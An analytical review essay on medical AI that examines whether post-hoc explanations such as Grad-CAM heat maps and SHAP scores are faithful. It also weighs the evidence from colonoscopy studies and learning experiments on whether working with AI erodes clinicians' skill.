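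They conclude only that transparency is one reason to prefer a model, and that an opaque model's greater accuracy may outweigh it. In an emergency, weighing reasons may take a doctor more time than it is worth. They also restrict the argument to models that are readable in themselves and to post-hoc explanations that closely match the model. They take no position on whether such explanations are possible for the most accurate opaque systems.

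### Could some skills safely lapse?

The second premise also assumes that doctors will need the skills that AI takes over. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a challenge to this from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System who spoke at *Newsweek*'s AI Health Summit. Chehade used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because the technology can now handle many of those complications. He expects medicine to solve the problems of AI as well, if people work at it.

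Chehade's example is a surgeon's recollection, not a study, but it shows when a skill can lapse without much harm. The technology has to be available whenever patients need it, and people must be able to recover from its failures without the lost skill. Planned keyhole surgery comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. A team can postpone the operation if the equipment is broken, and bleeding is often visible on the screen. But surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery partway through, so a hospital still needs someone with that skill.

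Diagnostic AI meets these conditions less well. A doctor can lose access to the software because the network fails while a patient with suspected meningitis waits for treatment, or because she moves to a hospital that has never bought it. The software's errors are also harder to notice. A surgeon who has never learned open surgery can still see bleeding, but a radiologist who has forgotten what early pneumonia looks like can't see that the AI has missed it.

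Some tasks pass the test. Doctors could forget how to estimate kidney function by hand with little harm, since many programs do the calculation and their results can be checked against each other. Hospitals could also preserve a rare skill in a few specialists, as long as patients could reach them in time. At the same summit, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked "what are the skills that we need to retain?" For diagnosis, they must include the skills doctors need to recognise a dangerous error and to treat urgent cases during an outage. The second premise holds in this narrower form, but how quickly those skills fade still has to be measured.

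### Do explanations pass on what the system knows?

Even if doctors need to learn, they may not be able to learn from the explanations developers provide. Ghassemi and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" in explanations of single cases. A heat map shows which region of the film mattered, but not what about it mattered. If the base of the right lung is highlighted, the model may have responded to the haze, the outline of the diaphragm or a tube lying across it. As Holm explains, the clinician has to infer which, and people tend to assume that the model relied on the same feature they noticed.

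The gap is a bigger problem for learning than for checking. A radiologist who knows that haze suggests pneumonia will read the map as confirming what she already believes. A student who doesn't yet know what to look for gets an area of the film to study, but still needs a teacher to explain what is in it.

Holm suggests adding text that names the features that most influenced the model's output. This would explain the output only if the text named the features the model actually used. A phrase such as "consolidation at the right base" seems more exact than a red patch on a heat map, so a false one could mislead a student more.

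Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, make the more basic objection that the reasons a post-hoc explanation gives are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions". They call its benefits "fool's gold" and the understanding it gives "ersatz", because users wrongly believe that they understand the model better. A study that Hatherley and colleagues review supports this worry, because explanations with no real information could produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

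The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. But an explanation can leave things out, as Jacovi and Goldberg expect, and still be true. For example, "The score depends mainly on the corner mark" may be true even though it omits almost everything about a neural network.

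Holm answers such objections with a comparison to physics. The ideal gas law helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related, even though it leaves out the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them. A simplified account of an AI might be useful in the same way. But physicists have measured where the gas law becomes inaccurate, such as at very high pressure, and Holm accepts that explanations of AI still have to reach that standard.

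Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations as aids to functional understanding, which means roughly that a doctor can predict how a change in the input would alter the output, even if she doesn't know how the model computes it. They cite a study in which explanations made people better at such predictions. For example, a doctor who knows that a sepsis score rises steeply with breathing rate can give the score less weight when a patient has just climbed the stairs. They add that doctors rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either.

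This is a good answer to the claim that an approximate explanation is worthless, but it doesn't justify an explanation that names the wrong cause. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a plan and blames the budget, when the real worry is what the plan would do to the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the plan, but anyone who believes the excuse will wrongly expect approval once funds arrive. Similarly, a doctor who believes that a pneumonia score depends on the haze, when it actually depends on the corner mark, will mispredict the score when a healthy patient's film has the mark on it.

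The comparison with human experts is also limited, because a consultant's tidied-up account of a diagnosis usually teaches sound medicine. The student can also ask follow-up questions and watch the consultant handle the next patient. Students can do neither with a heat map, although an LLM can at least answer questions.

### Known medicine and what the model found

The third premise covers two kinds of knowledge, and the critics' objections affect them differently. Clinicians can learn established medicine from any true account of it, but they can learn the patterns a model has found in its training data only from an explanation that is faithful to the model's reasoning.

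One diagnosis in the set that Nori and colleagues used is low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a teratoma, a type of tumour. A doctor who has never heard of this can learn from a correct account of the disease, however the model reached its answer, and she can check the account in a textbook. The diagnoses that put MAI-DxO ahead of doctors on the complex cases were already known to medicine, because the marker accepted only diagnoses that matched a published answer. The objection from Babic and colleagues therefore has little force here.

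But a textbook or a separate tutoring program could give the same account. The advantage of getting it from the diagnostic system is that the doctor reads about the disease while the patient is in front of her. The risk is that the system's diagnosis may be wrong. A student who reads an accurate description of pneumonia beside a chest X-ray that shows none may learn to see pneumonia where it is absent, which is a form of mis-skilling.

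The doctor who overlooked a genetic predisposition was learning known medicine. In another example from Lim and colleagues, a nurse suspects cardiac arrest but can't say why until a model points to the patient's breathing pattern. The nurse is also learning known medicine, because abnormal gasping is an established sign of cardiac arrest that a good textbook passage would have taught. In these examples, faithfulness matters for judging whether the model had a sound basis for its advice, rather than for learning the medicine.

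Lim and colleagues consider a proposal along these lines, in which an LLM writes justifications for another model's recommendations without reporting how that model reached them. They compare the LLM to a skilled speaker hired by a doctor to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. Students would be especially vulnerable because they don't yet know enough to spot a persuasive mistake. Lim and colleagues accept that an LLM would be valuable if it reasoned well and pointed out the other model's errors. Such an LLM could teach existing medical knowledge well and still be unable to teach what the other model had found.

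In one such finding, cited by Lim and colleagues, AI models could tell a patient's race from X-rays and other scans, although trained professionals could not. The models could do this even after the researchers accounted for obvious clues such as build, age and tissue density. A radiologist can't learn from a textbook what the models were detecting, and a plausible answer that an LLM wrote from the medical literature would be a guess. To learn the pattern, she would need an account of what the models' outputs depended on.

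Even then, she would have learned only what the model used, which could be a shortcut. Lim and colleagues discuss an example by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in which an AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a man called Hal, largely because he likes playing badminton. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that this helps Hal, since badminton might stand for something medically relevant or might reflect a bias in the training data. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton could stand for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values.

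The conversation might well be useful, but the doctor would be supplying the explanation's meaning herself, as a radiologist does with a heat map. She might decide that Hal would hate to lose his active life to the side effects of chemotherapy or, conversely, that a man fit enough for badminton is fit enough for chemotherapy. Hal can tell her what he values, but she would need data on other patients to find out whether playing badminton is related to how well the treatment works.

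## Does working with AI erode clinicians' skill?

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel. The endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching a screen for polyps in the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist usually removes them during the procedure. Hospitals judge this work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

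AI software can analyse colonoscopy video in real time and draw a box around anything that resembles a polyp. In a pooled analysis of randomised trials cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the detection rate was 44.7% with such software and 36.7% without it. A study of deskilling instead has to measure how well endoscopists perform without the software once they are used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported that experienced endoscopists performed worse unaided after using AI than before.

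### How skill could fade

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a paper on lung procedures, attributes deskilling to the loss of independent practice that comes with automation. An endoscopist using AI still handles the tube in every procedure but practises searching less. Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the software was on. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's box instead of searching systematically. Merely expecting help may have a similar effect. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

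AI also changes the feedback clinicians get. Suppose an endoscopist working alone notices a slightly raised patch, decides it is a polyp and removes it. A laboratory report later confirms or corrects her decision. If the AI draws a box around the patch before she has looked at it, she never finds out whether she would have noticed it herself.

But the box could also teach her. An endoscopist working alone gets no feedback on the polyps she misses. If a box appears in an area she has already finished searching, she finds out what she overlooked. So we can't tell from the mechanism alone whether unaided skill should fall or rise, and some researchers started out hoping it would rise.

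Other occupations offer some support for the worry. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Aviation is the usual comparison. Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which automation weakened pilots' manual flying, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which manual skills stayed largely intact while pilots got worse at keeping track of the situation and working out what had failed. The second pattern would be more worrying for diagnosis.

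### Sixty fewer patients in every thousand

Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures with the software in place, to give staff time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

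Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on the days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is a fall of 60 patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 16 to 105 fewer. A fall of 60 would be three-quarters the size of the gain from AI in the trials Zhou cites, which was 80 more patients per 1,000.

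Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if endoscopists get worse at working without AI, trials that compare their performance with and without it will exaggerate how much the software helps. Zhou replies that one would first have to check, for each trial, whether the endoscopists in the comparison group had been using AI at all.

### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were younger than those in the first (median age 59 against 62), and more of them were men (45.4% against 38.0%). Men have more adenomas, so Budzyń and colleagues consider the fall in detection more striking. But the age difference could explain part of the fall, because endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, which doesn't account for age differences within each group. They also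 did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The patients could have differed because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that a heavier workload, with less time per patient or more tired doctors, could have lowered detection by itself. The obvious way to check this is withdrawal time, meaning how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, but the records did not include it.

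The results with AI in the second period also fit an explanation other than lost skill. Endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of those 734 patients, or 25.3%. In an earlier trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. From a starting rate of 28.4%, that increase should have given about 34%. The endoscopists may have become so much worse at searching that the device could not make up for it. But the rates with and without AI would also both have been lower than expected, as they were, if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas or everyone was working in a hurry.

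Another objection, from Margondai and colleagues, is that two of the study's secondary outcomes, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for the total number of adenomas. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy (p = 0.071), a drop of about 20%, and the detection rate fell by about the same proportion.

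Advanced adenomas give the critics a better argument, because the average number found hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Endoscopists also found cancer in 6 of the 795 patients before and 8 of the 648 after. But these numbers are too small to be very reassuring, and the confidence interval for advanced adenomas is still consistent with a fall of nearly half. Large growths are also easier to see, as the physician Shazia Siddique points out in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, so declining vigilance would probably affect detection of the small ones first.

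Siddique also stresses that the best performers slipped most. Detection rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points at the two centres that started highest, at 29.4% and 39.7%, and fell less at the other two. This may be partly regression to the mean, which Budzyń and colleagues also mention. A centre's rate over three months depends on luck as well as skill, and a centre that ranks high has probably had some good luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Among the doctors, the five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, but chance could explain the men's fall.

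Finally, three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over 27 years. Osmani wonders whether the doctors had merely changed their habits. The distinction between learning and performance applies here too. An endoscopist who is used to the AI's box may search less carefully without it, even though she could still search as well as ever if she made the effort. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable explanation, "skill reallocation". With AI watching for polyps, an endoscopist may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. No one measured whether the Polish doctors did this. Under any of these explanations, an adenoma missed on a day without AI matters just as much to the patient.

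In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as designed to generate hypotheses, and they ask for trials to test whether the effect is genuine. That seems right. Detection did fall, but the study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in those centres that winter.

### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI again

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Six of the endoscopists were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers expected detection to rise with AI and stay higher after they removed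 it.

The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result. The measure depends on the endoscopist's own estimate of polyp size and is less well validated than the adenoma detection rate.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
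| Less experienced (7) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
| Experienced (6) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but the experienced ones did not. After they stopped using it, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before they started.

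There is almost no sign that the less experienced doctors learned anything lasting from the box, even though they had also gained well over a year of extra practice by the last phase. Their overall detection rate was 36.3% in that phase, compared with 31.9% at the start, so as a group they kept more than half of their gain. But some of them did very few procedures in the last phase, and these tended to be the doctors with low detection rates, which raised the overall rate. If all seven had kept exactly the rates they started with, that mix of procedures would have produced about 170 positive colonoscopies, compared with the actual 173.

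### What the null result can exclude

A trial that finds no significant change may still have missed a real one. For the experienced endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.93, comparing the last phase with the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the first-phase rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283 ÷ 0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives odds of 0.300, or a rate of about 23%. The upper end gives about 31%. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 50 patients per 1,000 to a gain of more than 20.

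The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but the two intervals overlap. A fall of two to five percentage points from 28.3% would fit both studies.

For the less experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. By the same calculation, their true rate after AI could be anywhere from about 27% to 39%. The low end would be a clear loss, and the high end would be close to the rate they reached with the software. Pedersen and colleagues write that their results count against skill erosion "at least for nonexperienced endoscopists", but their data are least informative about that group.

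The width of these intervals comes largely from the number of procedures. A standard formula gives the number needed in each phase for an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

By this formula, detecting a change from 30% to 35% requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 1,370 procedures per phase. Pedersen and colleagues planned for the same change but reported needing 688, about half as many. With the number of procedures in their final data, the chance of detecting a five-point change between the first and last phases was about 70% for the experienced group and a little over 40% for the other.

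The experienced endoscopists also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Removing the software would have had little effect on doctors who paid little attention to the software's box.

The two studies' results may also differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to a network failure, when doctors suddenly have to work without the software. The Norwegian trial applies better to a doctor who moves to a hospital without it and has months to readjust.

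### Three years at one centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no significant decline in endoscopists' unaided detection at a single centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had the AI software. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used a running tally of each endoscopist's results to track changes in detection. In procedures without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

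This is the longest follow-up of the three, and it is evidence against a steady loss of skill. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that people also improve through ordinary practice over three years. This could hide some harm from the AI. Every endoscopist had access to the software, so the study had no comparison group to show how much they would have improved without it. It also excluded procedures by novices.

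*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises a different problem. Endoscopists found adenomas of 6 mm or more, and invasive cancers, significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. The letter's interpretation is that the AI's boxes draw attention to tiny, harmless growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But the researchers matched the patients instead of randomising them, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI.

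Either way, this compares work with and without the software, so it is not evidence of deskilling. But it does cast doubt on the detection rate as a measure of skill. According to the letter, the rate has predicted later cancers because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel, and software that adds tiny adenomas to the count may break that link. A hospital that monitored only this rate could then miss a decline in its doctors' inspection skill.

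### Trainees who may never learn

Students who use AI may never acquire the kind of skill that experienced endoscopists already had. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) summarises an article in which Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School and his team propose three processes behind this "never-skilling". First, the AI supplies the answer, so students never develop the reasoning that leads to it. Second, students may not learn when to trust an output and when to check it. Third, they stop monitoring their own thinking and no longer recognise when they are unsure.

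*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a resident, a doctor in specialist training, who is planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. Traditionally the resident reads the images, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If software instead immediately classifies the fracture, recommends how to fix it and predicts the outcome, the resident may become very good at verifying an answer "without learning how to generate one". Unlike an experienced surgeon, the resident doesn't have years of cases to test the recommendation against.

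As Cottingham writes, there are few data on any of this in medicine. The seven less experienced Norwegians are not a test of it, because each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began and so already had the basic skill.

Outside medicine, researchers have run randomised experiments on people learning something. Scientific American describes one by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%, and the difference was especially large on questions about finding errors in code. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with AI. Those with AI did better at first, but once the researchers took it away, they solved fewer problems than the others.

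*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several such experiments, which had mixed results. High-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice but worse afterwards on their own, though a version of the AI designed as a tutor largely prevented this harm. In another experiment, people did better with AI and neither better nor worse once they worked without it.

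These experiments have proper comparison groups, which the colonoscopy studies lack, and their results fit Liu and his team's argument fairly well. But the experiments are short, and a quiz an hour after a coding task cannot show what a doctor will be able to do after five years of training, during which senior doctors will question her and some of her diagnoses will turn out to be wrong.

The history of calculators is a reason to be cautious about predicting that AI will erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. They add that calculators left the thinking to the student, whereas an LLM can take it over. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about judgement and interpretation. This is a plausible reason to expect a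 different result with LLMs, but nobody has yet shown one in medical students.

### Radiology, pathology and LLMs

There is even less direct evidence in other specialties. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in the summer of 2026 for studies of AI in diagnosis, including any that tested doctors without AI after they had used it. Of the nine studies Sánchez appraises in detail, only the Polish one measured how well doctors kept their skill. Sánchez selected the nine by judgement, and they do not include the Norwegian trial, so this is not a complete count. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among the staff who perform the scans.

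Some figures cited as evidence of deskilling don't measure a loss of skill. A review by Heudel, in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, lists the Polish result alongside a 12% rise in false-positive recalls in radiology and diagnostic reversals of more than 30% in pathology. The radiologists made those errors while AI was giving them wrong prompts, and the pathologists were under time pressure. This may be automation bias, but a doctor who follows bad advice from AI may still perform well without it. Cottingham also mentions radiology residents whose error rates fell after they had examined X-rays with AI. Laurah Turner, who directs AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, warns in the same article that this result and the Polish one are not really comparable, because the populations, designs and specialties all differ.

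The gap between how widely doctors use AI and the evidence on how it affects their skill is especially wide for LLMs. More than 80% of US physicians report using AI in their work, according to a survey cited in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, and a reported 65% of doctors have used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that most regard AI as a complement to their own expertise, but it did not test their reasoning. Sánchez found one randomised trial of LLM help with open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%. The trial did not measure how well doctors perform on their own after months of such help.

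Even so, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey reported by Scientific American feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### A box gives no reason

None of the three colonoscopy studies tested whether explanations protect skill. The software marks a spot on the screen, and the endoscopist has to work out what is suspicious about it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest future work on explainable AI as one possible remedy for deskilling, along with techniques that force doctors to think for themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest future work on displays that show how uncertain the software is and which visual features led it to mark the spot.

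Explanations might not help much with this skill. If endoscopists get worse because they search less, a reason attached to the box arrives after the software has already done the searching. It might teach a doctor why a flat, pale patch deserves attention, but she would still need practice at finding the next one herself. When a doctor works out a diagnosis from a written case, the skill at risk is reasoning. An LLM that sets out its reasons gives her an example to learn from, but it also does more of the reasoning she would otherwise have practised.

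## What can heat maps and feature scores show about a model's basis?

Developers usually explain an image classifier with a heat map and a risk score with a feature attribution. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI for sorting scans of unborn babies. Of these, 63 used some explanation method, and 48 used Grad-CAM or a close relative. Only 22 measured whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

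### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, a common type of neural network for images. Such a network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so its layers keep the image's layout. The last of these layers consists of many feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they discuss, and the number in each cell shows how strongly the map's learned pattern is present in that part of the image. One map might respond to hazy texture and another to printed letters. Training determines the patterns, and many may not match anything we have a name for.

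Grad-CAM turns these grids into one heat map in four steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the score for pneumonia.
2. For every cell in every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each feature map. This average is the feature map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace any negative total with zero.

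In symbols:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the score, Aᵏ is feature map number k, i and j are a cell's row and column, Z is the number of cells, αₖ is the weight, and L is the heat map. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to keep only the regions that raise the score. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

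Suppose a network has just two feature maps. The first responds to haze, with a value of 5 at the base of the right lung and a weight of 0.4. The second responds to printed letters, with a value of 3 in the corner of the film and a weight of 2. The lung base gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 and the corner gets 2 × 3 = 6, so the corner is the brightest part of the heat map.

### What a bright region means

A region is bright if patterns that tend to raise the score are strongly present there. The last step sums over the patterns, so the map doesn't show which ones were present. This causes the "interpretability gap" that Ghassemi and colleagues describe, in which a heat map shows which region mattered but not what about it mattered.

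Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM finds the cat, but they say such a coarse map doesn't make clear why the network chose the label "tiger cat". To address this, they multiplied the heat map by a sharper one made with guided backpropagation. The combined picture, Guided Grad-CAM, brought out the cat's stripes.

The averaging in step 3 can also make Grad-CAM colour regions that had no effect on the score, because each feature map gets a single weight for the whole image. Suppose haze raises the pneumonia score when it is in the lungs but has no effect when it is below the diaphragm. The haze map still gets a positive weight, so Grad-CAM colours haze in both places.

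The grid is also coarse. If 14 cells span a film 40 cm wide, each cell is almost 3 cm across, which is larger than many of the lung nodules a radiologist looks for.

Brightness doesn't measure the model's confidence either. Software usually rescales each heat map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour, so a film that scores 0.05 for pneumonia can have as red a patch as one that scores 0.95. Surgeons noticed this in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*. One commented, "You know it is looking there but not whether it's confident," and heat maps got the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations the surgeons tried.

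Some cues have no specific location in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to only one kind of cue. If such a network can separate films labelled positive from those labelled negative, a classifier could use that cue as a shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, overall sharpness and contrast both worked as shortcuts. A classifier that relied on sharpness would be using the whole film, so no single region of a heat map could reveal that reliance.

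### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

SHAP is a widely used method for patient records. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline. SHAP starts at the baseline, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, and records how much each changes the predicted risk. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

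Take two invented models that predict a patient's risk of dying from two inputs. The baseline is a young patient with normal oxygen.

| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 10% |
| Low oxygen only | 25% | 30% |
| Old age only | 15% | 20% |
| Both factors | 40% | 40% |

Under Model A, an old patient with low oxygen has a risk of 40%. Revealing oxygen first adds 15 points (from 10% to 25%), and revealing it after age adds 25 (from 15% to 40%), for an average of 20. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 10. The two scores add up to 30 points, the full difference between the patient's risk and the 10% baseline.

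Under Model B, oxygen adds 20 points and age adds 10 in either order, so the scores are again 20 and 10, although the models work differently. They give different risks for any patient who has only one of the factors. If a hospital admitted everyone with a risk above 28%, it would admit a young patient with low oxygen under Model B and send the same patient home under Model A.

The general formula for the score of input i is:

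φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each share is one half. The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins the inputs in S.

Lundberg and Lee prove that no other scores of this additive kind have three properties at once. The scores add up to the difference from the baseline, a missing input gets zero, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's score doesn't fall. The scores for both invented models meet these sensible requirements, but the requirements don't ensure that a doctor can tell the models apart.

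The scores leave out a medically interesting difference between the models. In Model A, low oxygen raises the risk by 15 points in young patients and 25 in old ones, and SHAP splits the extra 10 points equally between age and oxygen. In Model B, age doesn't change the effect of low oxygen. A student who wanted to learn how age and oxygen combine would get the same two scores from both models.

The scores can also mislead a doctor who wants to predict the model's output, which is the functional understanding that Hatherley and colleagues hope explanations can give. If the patient's oxygen returned to normal, Model A's output would fall by 25 points, which is more than oxygen's score of 20.

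Feature scores also depend on the baseline. If we compare the same patient with an old patient who has normal oxygen, Model A gives oxygen 25 points and age none. Age would get no points here even if Model A uses age, because both patients are old and age can't explain the difference between them.

A model with 22 inputs, like the Sepsis ImmunoScore, has about 4.2 million possible sets of inputs, so software has to estimate the SHAP scores from a sample of those sets or use a faster method designed for that type of model. Most models also can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with typical values from other patients. It often assumes that inputs vary independently, which can lead it to test the model on combinations of values that no real patient has.

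### What no such score can guarantee

The two invented models illustrate a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for images.

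The theorem concerns what would happen to the output if one input moved a little from the patient's actual value. A doctor might want to know whether the predicted risk would rise or fall, or whether the input matters at all. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The family of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near the patient, it must include models that behave that way there and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

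Under these assumptions, a rule that uses only the input's score to decide whether the model has a certain behaviour can do no better than tossing a weighted coin. Its specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity. If the rule detects the behaviour at least 80% of the time in every model that has it, it also gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some model without it.

For example, a model might predict risk from oxygen saturation alone. If it outputs 40% for a patient whose saturation is 88%, and 10% at the baseline saturation of 97%, completeness requires a score of 30 points. The score is the same whether the predicted risk is still rising steeply as saturation falls past 88% or levelled off once saturation reached 90%. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, when a model has more inputs, one can always adjust its behaviour far from the patient to produce any score, without changing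 how it behaves nearby.

This worst-case result shows that the scores are not guaranteed to be a good guide, but they might still be one for a particular hospital's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, such as using the gradient alone, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

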